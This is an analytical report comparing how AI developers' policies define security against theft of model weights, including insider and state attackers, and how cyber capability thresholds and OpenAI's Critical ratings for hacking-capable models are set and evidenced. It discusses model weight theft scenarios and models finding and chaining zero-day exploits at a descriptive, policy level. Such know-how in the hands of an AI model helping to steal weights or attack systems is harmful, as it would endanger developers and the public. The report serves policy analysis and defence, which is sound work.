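A footnote limits Anthropic's commitment on employees to "basic" insider risk, from people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Despite the name, "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. If the senior researcher from the earlier example has that access through her job, she falls outside ASL-3, although RAND expects an SL3 system to stop her. Read literally, the two definitions also overlap, because an employee who may request temporary access but does not yet have it fits both.

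Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. It gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, reprinted in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 is meant to prevent misuse in which many people have unrestricted access to a model that can help make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk.

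The argument about jailbreaks may well be right, because anyone with an account can try one. The argument about numbers is weaker, because a single employee who publishes the weights gives everyone unrestricted access, and the company cannot recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. How much the change matters depends on how likely it is that an employee would do this, and Anthropic gives no estimate.

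Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's non-binding plans of October 2024 included controls on these employees: ending permanent high-privilege access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weights to detect thieves. Such controls make theft by an insider harder, but Anthropic does not promise that they will prevent it.

By version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic had separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic itself undertakes to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the weapons risk. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, wide monitoring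 of internal development and published risk reports. It does not bind itself to SL4, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

This is a change from 2025, when version 2.2 made protection against state-level thieves a minimum requirement for models that dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic now presents comparable protection as something all leading developers should adopt together. The industry recommendation for automated research is much stricter on insiders than ASL-3, because it covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

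Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), uses RAND's numbering but adds "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. These measures could include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and tests that imitate advanced hacking groups. Google recommends this level for models that reach its critical thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams.

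Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures, which RAND presents as information for security teams rather than as a compliance standard. Google can therefore use different technology to meet the same goals, but an auditor cannot pass or fail Google by checking it against the SL3 list.

Google weighs security against the harm it does to innovation. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks, but it considers security levels above 2+ unwarranted because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm after a theft. This reasoning depends on defenders adapting faster than the thief can act, and Google doesn't estimate either speed. The levels are only recommendations, so Google may accept weaker security if it at least matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that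 the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also says its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, lists security controls instead of attackers. For models that reach its "High" capability threshold, OpenAI requires layered defences, strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that covers both amateur hackers and foreign intelligence services.

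OpenAI aligns these controls with several established standards, but this does not show which attackers OpenAI means to protect against. One of the standards is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. RAND lists the strictest version, FedRAMP High, as one of many measures for SL4. OpenAI does not specify which version it means, and meeting FedRAMP High alone would not amount to SL4.

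In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified a security standard for "Critical" models, and it committed to halt further development of a model at that threshold until it had. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 terms may not be its final position.

The table compares these statements with SL3. An "ordinary insider" is an employee without access to the systems that process the weights, and a "sophisticated insider" is one who has that access or can request it.

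| Attacker | RAND, SL3 | Anthropic, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Google, Security Level 2+ (April 2026) | OpenAI, High (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | In scope | In scope | In scope | External adversaries, types not named |
| Ordinary insider | In scope | In scope | In scope | Internal adversaries, types not named |
| Sophisticated insider | In scope | Out of scope | Insiders in scope, no distinction by access | Internal adversaries, types not named |
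| Untargeted state activity | In scope when the operation fits OC1 to OC3 | In scope | Not named, but SL2 covers many untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| Targeted state operation | Out of scope at OC4 and OC5 | Out of scope | Not named | Not specified |

Developers that sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary European Union code that they can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must make the kind of statement that OpenAI's list lacks. They must define a "security goal" that specifies the threat actors their measures are intended to protect against. The goal must include external non-state threats, insider threats and other expected threat actors, and take account of at least the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The developer still decides how capable an attacker to plan for. The wording also leaves it open to dispute whether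 a goal deals adequately with insiders if it covers only employees without access to the weights.

### Operations, actors and levels in between

RAND defines its tiers by the operation, Google by the type of actor, and Anthropic by a mix of the two. The difference matters when a capable group makes a modest effort. Suppose a state-sponsored group sends carefully tailored phishing emails to three Anthropic employees, using only publicly available tools. RAND might well place the attack in OC2 or OC3. Readers could disagree about whether ASL-3 covers it. One could exclude the attack because a state programme has specifically targeted the company, while another could include it because Anthropic explains "non-targeted techniques" as "not novel attack chains", and these emails are not novel.

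Google's Security Level 2+ is aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which RAND assigns to OC3, so it covers much the same attackers as SL3. Google still treats SL3 as a further step, with additional measures to prevent any one person from gaining access alone and to stop data from leaving. The "+" therefore seems to mean a weaker or less complete defence against similar attackers. Google says the measures added for 2+ are designed to "address risks" from these attackers, which is a looser claim than RAND's "likely thwart", and an outsider cannot tell how much looser.

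ASL-3 also falls between RAND's levels. It goes beyond SL2 by including organised crime and some insiders, but falls short of SL3 by excluding the employees best placed to steal the weights. Google's "2+" and Anthropic's "3" reflect different choices about which attackers to protect against, but a regulator might read them as a ranking.

A developer could remove much of this ambiguity in a few sentences: "We expect to stop an outside OC3 operation and theft by any single employee, including one with access to the weights. We plan for up to 20 attempts a year. These expectations also cover copies held by our partners. We do not expect to stop OC4 operations." Outsiders could then dispute the number of attempts or ask for evidence that partners' copies are protected. None of the three developers states how many attempts its security should withstand.

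A statement about weights also leaves out other assets, such as research techniques. For these, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the five attacker categories to define insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A developer starts with a suitable level of protection for its weights and adds measures for its techniques, mainly by limiting how much any one person knows or any one system holds. The two levels can differ. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target could aim for level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques. At ISL4 and ISL5, the measures may include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to disrupt work more than the equivalent levels for weights, because researchers constantly share ideas in conversations and documents.

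### Whether one company can stop a state

One argument for leaving targeted state operations out of a company's promise is that defending against them may not be feasible. RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024, and even SL4 may require a company to change how it sets up its data centres and to accept slower, less convenient work. Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to build its defences while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Google says its recommended levels will have limited social value unless the whole field applies them. A thief who cannot take Google's weights may be able to take a similar model from a less secure rival.

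Critics can reply that this leaves the most serious theft uncovered. Google recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research because an attacker with enough computing power could use one to quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities, which it says could be catastrophic. States are among the attackers most likely to have that computing power. If every developer waits for the others, none will have promised to stop that theft. The point about rivals also fails when one developer is well ahead, because attackers then can't steal a comparable model elsewhere.

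Anthropic partly accepts this reply. Its first commitment applies if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It then commits to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, Anthropic commits to match or exceed their protection. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A developer in a close race with secretive competitors would rarely have the clear evidence that the first commitment requires.

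The feasibility argument is also weaker for SL4 than for SL5. RAND judged only SL5 "currently not possible", and the standard operations that SL4 should stop are far more numerous than top-priority ones. A developer may reasonably decline to promise to stop a state's top-priority operation, but that does not explain why it promises nothing about standard ones. The reason may be cost or the state of the technology. One important SL4 measure is confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

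RAND suggests that developers that may need a high security level within a few years start the slowest measures before completing the lower levels. Changes to data centres are an obvious candidate, since a company cannot make them in the weeks between discovering that a model is dangerous and deciding whether to use it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, which explore unconventional ways to secure models against the world's best-resourced attackers. If they succeed, Anthropic may be able to make a stronger promise, but it has not committed to a date for one.

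## How to read a developer's cyber capability threshold

Unlike a security level, a cyber capability threshold describes what a model could do for an attacker, or on its own.

Most developers write a threshold in one or two long sentences. The easiest way to read it is to look for five things: the human actor the model helps, the target, how much the model does without people, the harm that could follow, and the baseline against which the developer measures the model's contribution. If any of these is missing, careful readers will probably make different assumptions about it.

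OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify neither a human actor nor a baseline, although its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the same table, specifies both. A model meets that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

### The thresholds side by side

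Under OpenAI's threshold, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

Critical also has two conditions, and either is enough. The first is that a model equipped with tools can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them, without human intervention. The second is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end.

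These definitions date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite, but it had apparently not replaced these definitions by November 2026. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explained a new model's Critical rating in almost the same terms as the first condition.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sorts cyber capability into three tiers. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. Tier 2 repeats most of the definition of High but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", so OpenAI has two versions of High, only one of which specifies a human actor.

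Google has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in February 2025, and the table uses Amazon's and Meta's wording from that year.

| Threshold | Human actor | Target | What the model does itself | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
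| OpenAI, High | None | "Reasonably hardened" targets, or any operationally relevant flaw | Automates whole operations, or finds and exploits flaws | Far more attacks of existing kinds | None in the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | "Many" hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | Everything, or everything after receiving a goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | None in the threshold |
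| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | As for High | As for High | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | None in the threshold |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | None | None | Not specified | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon (2025) | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | New, high-value flaws | Automates the writing and use of exploits | No figure | Publicly available research and tools |
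| Meta (2025) | None | A company network that follows best practice, for example fully updated and with multifactor authentication | The whole attack | No figure | Whether the model uniquely enables the attack |

Microsoft also grades cyber capability by human tiers, naming a low-skilled actor and a well-resourced expert actor. Magic does this more precisely, specifying an undergraduate with a fixed time limit and budget. Google's thresholds, Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's two main thresholds have no human tier. A reader who knows only that a model "crossed the cyber threshold" therefore cannot tell whether the model turns beginners into competent hackers or makes competent hackers much faster.

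A model that lets a criminal group attack ten times as many companies but teaches beginners almost nothing could reach OpenAI's High threshold, because it removes a limit on the number of attacks. It could still fall short of a threshold based on low-skilled actors. A model that teaches beginners to break into poorly protected systems could meet the low-skilled threshold but not High. It would reach High only if a shortage of skilled people counts as an "existing bottleneck", and OpenAI's wording leaves that unclear.

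Anthropic appears to have no formal cyber threshold. Its record of policy changes from September 2023 to May 2026 covers thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyber. Its July 2026 recommendations to the industry on securing weights concern the same two dangers. Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, so it can still restrict a model that is very good at hacking, but outsiders have no published cyber threshold to check that decision against.

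### What the choice of baseline changes

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose an attack takes a criminal group 100 hours without AI, 20 hours with the best public model and 15 hours with a new one. The new model saves 85 hours against Google's baseline of no generative AI, but only 5 hours against Amazon's baseline, which includes public tools.

A baseline that moves with public tools helps a developer estimate how much worse a new release will make things. However, small increases in capability can add up to a large increase without any single model crossing the threshold. If each new model cuts the remaining time by a quarter, the group's 20 hours shrink to under 5 after five releases, and each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest.

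With a fixed baseline, every gain in capability counts, but every good model eventually crosses the threshold, even if it adds nothing to what attackers already have. Google measures capability against a world without generative AI, then addresses this problem by considering other public models' capabilities and safeguards when it decides whether a release is acceptable. A model can therefore cross Google's threshold and still be released with little extra protection if a competitor's equally capable model has few safeguards.

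OpenAI tracks a kind of risk only if the harmful outcome was not possible with the tools available in 2021 at the same scale, for the same actor or at the same cost. This comparison explains why cybersecurity is on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI does not require staff to repeat it when they rate a particular model.

### What the vague words leave open

"Severe" is the only one of the vague words that OpenAI defines with numbers, and it gives two sets. In the framework that defines High and Critical, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In OpenAI's regulatory framework, the term includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed nobody and caused $5 billion in damage would meet the second standard but fall far short of the first. Yet OpenAI defines the most dangerous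 class of model the same way in both documents, so the capability meant to signal severe harm is the same even though the dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has a different problem, which is that it can be read in two ways. Expected harm normally means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a model that adds a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster adds $2 billion in expected harm. If the $2 billion itself has to count as severe, the model may fall short of the threshold. The other reading is that only the disaster has to be severe, and the model crosses the threshold by making it more likely. This second reading sets a much lower threshold, and needs some minimum probability to stop every model from crossing it.

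"Hardened" can describe either software or an organisation. A fully updated browser is hardened if its design makes flaws difficult to exploit and limits the damage when someone succeeds. A bank's network is hardened partly because people watch it and respond to intruders. A model might be excellent at attacking the browser, where it can keep trying without anyone responding, but poor at attacking the bank. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened "systems" in one condition and hardened "targets" in the other, and does not specify whether the targets include defenders.

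"Reasonably hardened" presumably means something less, such as a company that installs updates promptly and requires multifactor authentication. Meta's threshold gives almost exactly that example, which makes it easier to test because an evaluator can build such a network and see whether the model gets in. Two evaluators using OpenAI's phrase could build quite different networks that both fit the definition.

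The word "many" appears only in the first condition for Critical, and OpenAI gives no number for it. Three systems would probably be too few, and a hundred would surely be enough. It is also unclear how to count systems that share software. If several browsers use the same component, one flaw in it may expose all of them. An attacker would care about the number of victims, while someone judging the model's skill would want it to succeed against unrelated designs.

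"Meaningful" is hardest to interpret when people still do part of the work. A model that saves an expert team two days in a month-long operation has helped, but a search engine also helps. The word could refer to the time saved, the chance of success or the number of attacks the team can run, and a model may improve one of these without affecting the others.

### Two descriptions of High

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post published that December, gave a different account of High. The post said that the company meant models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". It also included models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial plants. (A remote exploit works over a network, without prior access to the victim's machine.)

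The two descriptions give the same result for a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without help, but different results for weaker models, as three invented cases show.

| Invented model | Framework text, April 2025 | Post, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs whole attacks on reasonably protected companies, using known flaws and making no effort to hide | High | Probably not High |
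| Writes working remote exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems, but only after a person finds the flaw | Probably not High | High |
| Advises experts on a stealthy intrusion into a factory, which they carry out themselves | High only if expert advice was the bottleneck | High |

The first model automates operations on a large scale, which is the framework text's central concern, but it uses no zero-days and its attacks are neither complex nor stealthy. The second automates only half of "discovery and exploitation". Someone defending a High rating could argue that writing the exploit was itself the bottleneck. OpenAI's wording allows this argument because it introduces the two forms of automation with "including", which leaves room for others.

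The December description is therefore stricter in some ways and looser in others. It drops the framework's emphasis on scale and adds stealth. It also brings High closer to Critical, since both now involve zero-days in well-protected systems. The remaining differences are that Critical requires zero-days of all severity levels, in many critical systems, without human intervention.

The framework is the formal policy, so it should take precedence where the two conflict. But OpenAI presented the December text as an explanation of what it meant, two months before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. An outsider cannot tell which description OpenAI's evaluators had in mind.

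### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. It cited scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model met the definition. According to its regulatory framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it.

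An OpenAI evaluation can rule the capability out, establish it, or do neither, and in the last case OpenAI may apply the higher rating anyway. This is sensible when a mistaken low rating would do more harm than a mistaken high one. This practice also means that a rating partly reflects how good the tests are. If two developers have identical models, the one with weaker tests will sooner reach the point where it can't rule the capability out.

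The next change of level concerned Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

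On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met it, and that Astra was the first model to receive this rating.

The first High rating and the first Critical one came about seven months apart, but they rest on different standards of proof, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how fast hacking ability grew. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, and rated Astra Critical after deciding that the evidence showed the capability. On the earlier standard, Astra would have been rated Critical on 7 August.

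### The evidence for Astra's rating

OpenAI first reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The score is weak evidence about the Critical threshold, which concerns flaws nobody knows about. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training (contamination).

It therefore built an internal version with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra managed to run code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced far less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in a chain of exploits. That unplanned result is better evidence for Critical than the perfect score, because nobody had supplied those flaws.

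In further tests led by experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a chain of exploits that started when the browser opened a web file, escaped the sandbox (the barrier meant to confine a compromised browser) and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI concluded that its investigation as a whole showed that Astra met the threshold, but did not say which condition it met. Its opening summary closely follows the first condition, on zero-days in many systems, and the evidence also fits that condition better. The second condition requires the model to plan and complete a novel attack from a broad goal, and the published results do not include such an attack. For example, the browser attack began after the browser had opened the file, so it did not test whether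 Astra could choose a victim and deliver the file to them.

The table compares the published evidence with each part of the first condition.

| Part of the condition | What OpenAI reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Finds zero-days and writes working exploits | Two zero-days in V8, and working chains from unknown flaws in the expert-led tests | How many attempts failed |
| Hardened | A browser and an operating system that OpenAI calls hardened | Which products and settings it tested |
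| Many real-world critical systems | Results for browser software and one operating system | Whether these count as "many", and as critical systems |
| All severity levels | Serious flaws, including full control of a computer | How results varied by severity |
| Without human intervention | Astra found the flaws and built the chains | What the experts leading the tests contributed |

The evidence is strong for the first row and thin for the third. OpenAI does not argue that a flaw in a browser or operating system reaches many critical systems, though it reasonably could, since both run on many computers, including those in hospitals and power companies. In its opening summary, OpenAI describes a model working "without a person guiding each step". The formal condition on human involvement is stricter, because guiding even one step in twenty counts as intervention.

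Outsiders can check a little of this. Once V8's maintainers fix the two zero-days and publish the details, anyone can confirm that the flaws existed and how serious they were, but not that Astra found them unaided. The tests are harder to repeat because OpenAI's benchmark of recent flaws is internal, and the scores come not from the default version of Astra but from one available through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work. OpenAI promised more detail in the documentation at launch. In August, it had also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and their findings could fill some of these gaps.

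A second Critical rating came with more evidence that outsiders can verify. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. Astra's published evidence included no outside judgement like Mozilla's. But these hundreds of flaws are in only two products, and the condition is based on the number of systems. The words "used" and "helped" also leave it unclear how much humans were involved.

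The Insider listed three models' scores on ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, scored 32.1 per cent, while Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, both rated Critical, scored 42.4 and 48.5 per cent. OpenAI bases its ratings on all the evidence together, not on a cut-off for this test, so nobody outside the company can predict how it would rate a model that scored between 32.1 and 42.4 per cent.

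### Whether a calculation could replace the judgement

Astra's case shows that a capability threshold's test results can be only loosely connected to the rating, and the rating only loosely connected to the harm the developer wants to prevent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) criticises developers' cyber thresholds on these grounds and proposes estimating the risk with a Bayesian network.

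A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, with an arrow wherever one factor affects another. Each factor has a set of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. When new evidence arrives about one factor, the rules of probability determine how much the estimates for the others should change.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Before testing, evaluators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can reliably write exploits for hardened software. They then run an exercise that a model with this ability would pass 80 per cent of the time, and a model without it 10 per cent of the time. The model passes. The chance that it has the ability is now

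(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77 per cent.

The next step links the model's ability to the risk of harm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a serious criminal group gets past the model's safeguards and uses it in a major attack. Such an attack has a 2 per cent chance of causing severe harm if the model has the ability and a 0.5 per cent chance if it does not. The annual risk of severe harm was about 0.19 per cent before the exercise and is about 0.33 per cent after it. Better safeguards that cut the chance of misuse from 20 to 5 per cent would reduce the risk to about 0.08 per cent, which is lower than before the exercise even though the model is just as capable.

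A developer could then set its threshold as a level of risk, such as 0.2 per cent a year. The model would exceed that level after the exercise and fall back below it once the safeguards improved. Critics could see which number they disputed, whereas the word "meaningful" in a conventional threshold might obscure the same disagreement.

The network's inputs are hard to estimate. If the assumed chance of severe harm from a capable model rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the risk after the exercise rises nearly fivefold, to about 1.6 per cent. No exercise with the model can settle the chance of severe harm, because it depends on the victims, the defenders and the attackers' plans, and severe cyber attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate. Someone therefore has to guess it, and the network shows that this guess affects the risk more than the test result does.

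Developers have good reasons to rely on judgement at present. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. It decides in advance which levels of performance suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, then also weighs red-team results, expert advice and the quality of the tests. A rule based only on the ExploitBench score, for example, would have become useless once Astra reached 100 per cent and OpenAI suspected contamination.

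Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the actual capability threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold and what to do. If they judge that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some "subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Moving an alert threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would see the same thing if a company moved it simply to release the model.

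Developers also base their thresholds on how harm could happen. Before OpenAI tracks a risk, it requires a plausible causal path to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. Google looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along each main path it can foresee. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that developers ignore harm, but the published thresholds leave out most of the reasoning that connects a capability to the amount of damage it could cause. The Frontier Model Forum's observation about computing power, that the easiest threshold to measure can be a poor guide to risk, could also apply to precise probabilities in a network.

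A developer has a better case for relying on judgement when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold than when explaining the decision afterwards. OpenAI could have stated which condition Astra met, how many different systems it broke into, how many hours of expert help it received and what result would have kept its rating at High. There is a strong case for withholding detailed exploits because they would help attackers, but attackers would learn very little from the number of systems or the hours of help.

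## How to translate between resource tiers, skill levels and capability thresholds

Suppose a policymaker has to decide whether three documents about one AI developer describe the same danger. A security plan names OC3 as the attacker to stop, a test report describes the developer's new model as "expert-level" at hacking, and an announcement gives the model a High rating.

The labels grade different things. OC3 is a class of attack operation, "expert-level" is the difficulty of a task that the model completed, and High is a capability level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A reader therefore cannot convert one directly into another, but three other scales might connect them.

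### Scales that could connect the labels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades hacking tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* bases these levels on the skill and experience a human would need to complete the task. Apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, expert-level tasks typically need more than ten years, and practitioner-level tasks presumably fall in between.

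Years of experience are easy to picture but only loosely related to difficulty. Someone who has studied browsers for three years may find a browser flaw that a network administrator with fifteen years' experience would miss. UK AISI also measures difficulty by the time an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes its times from human attempts for over a third of the tasks in one suite and from experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours. Time and experience can differ, since a task might need ten years of experience but only twenty minutes of work. Neither measure includes the attacker's budget, team size or ability to avoid detection.

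*Threat Models* (2024), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, sorts the help a model gives into a matrix. The rows show who receives the help, from non-technical people to nation states, with a last row for a model acting alone. The columns separate an upgrade in expertise, an upgrade in scale, and the creation of tools by third parties.

An expertise upgrade lets a technical non-expert run an attack from end to end. With the same upgrade, a niche expert, such as a cybercrime organisation, can reach hardened targets, and a cybersecurity expert can run an advanced persistent threat (APT), usually a long, covert intrusion. A scale upgrade lets the cybercrime organisation send tailored fraudulent messages in bulk. The matrix is a good list of risks, but it has no headcounts, budgets or cut-offs.

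The last candidate is Zhang's scheme, proposed mainly for developers that publish their weights. It gives each attacker a separate tier for technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. No single tier determines how dangerous the attacker is. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five.

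"Technical sophistication" means skill with AI models, from typing prompts to altering weights. Hacking skill counts as domain knowledge, so a veteran hacker whose only experience with AI is using a chatbot would score low on technical sophistication.

### A translation table

The table compares the policymaker's three labels with one cell of Irregular's matrix and a completed profile in Zhang's scheme. "Stated" means the source gives the information, "inferable" means a reader can work it out with some risk of error, and "undefined" means the reader would have to make it up.

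| What she needs to know | RAND, OC3 (outside group) | UK AISI, expert level | OpenAI, High | Irregular, expertise upgrade for a niche expert | Zhang, completed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the label grades | Stated: an operation | Stated: a task | Stated: a model | Stated: help to an actor | Stated: an actor |
| Skill | Stated: 10 experienced professionals | Stated: typically over 10 years' experience | Undefined | Inferable: strong in one area | Stated |
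| Money | Stated: up to $1 million | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Stated |
| Time | Stated: several months | Inferable: up to about 12 hours | Undefined | Undefined | Stated |
| Target | Inferable: an average technology company | Inferable: a system built for the test | Stated for one condition: "reasonably hardened" | Stated: hardened | Undefined |
| Staying hidden | Inferable: needed for most operations lasting months | Undefined | Undefined in the framework, mentioned in the December 2025 post | Undefined | Undefined |

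Only the first row has an entry from every source, and those entries all differ. Skill is the best link between OC3 and "expert-level", but RAND doesn't say how many years make a professional "experienced", so OC3's ten professionals could be either practitioners or experts on AISI's scale.

Even if all ten are experts, an OC3 operation takes far more work than an expert-level task. The earlier estimate of 5 person-years for an OC3 operation is 10,000 hours at eight hours a day, more than 800 times the longest task in AISI's suite. Completing an expert-level task shows that a model can do one difficult piece of work, but an OC3 operation combines many pieces, some of which involve waiting, hiding or dealing with people.

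High is even harder to match with OC3, because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a team, budget or duration. A particular model rated High might give a small group the abilities of an OC3 crew, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

### One model on every scale

A hypothetical model could get very different ratings on different scales. With $500 of computing, it finds an unknown flaw in a fully updated mail server and writes a working exploit, and it can do the same with other well-defended software. But once inside a company's network, it sets off alarms, and the security team removes it within two days.

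| Scale | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI task levels | Expert at finding and exploiting flaws | These tasks do not require the model to hide |
| OpenAI, High | Probably reached | The model automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Unclear | The condition on zero-days does not require hiding, but depends on what counts as "many" critical systems |
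| Irregular, niche expert | Large expertise upgrade | The model opens up hardened targets |
| Irregular, cybersecurity expert | Small expertise upgrade | Running an APT requires long, covert access |
| RAND categories | None for the model alone | The categories describe operations, including their people and resources |
| Zhang's attributes | None for the model alone | The attributes describe the actor who uses the model |

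RAND's tiers can cover an operation that uses the model, but they fit it awkwardly. Suppose a lone OC2 hacker buys access to the model. OC2 scores low for finding individual zero-days, but with the model the hacker may match a state at finding them. The hacker still cannot tap a country's telephone network or place an agent in the target company. One reader could move the operation up to OC3 because of the zero-days, while another could leave it in OC2 because the attacker is still one person with $10,000.

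Whether two days is enough depends on the attack. A criminal group that encrypts a hospital's files overnight and demands a ransom does not need to hide for weeks. But a thief slowed by an SL4 limit on outgoing data may need more than eleven days to copy a large model. The security team would probably stop the theft in that time unless people could keep the intrusion hidden.

Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant on dwell time, the period between a break-in and its detection. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 42 per cent of intrusions were detected within a week. Many attackers therefore had little time, though the figures do not show how many had already finished. Intrusions can be detected quickly because the defenders are good or because the attacker sends a ransom note.

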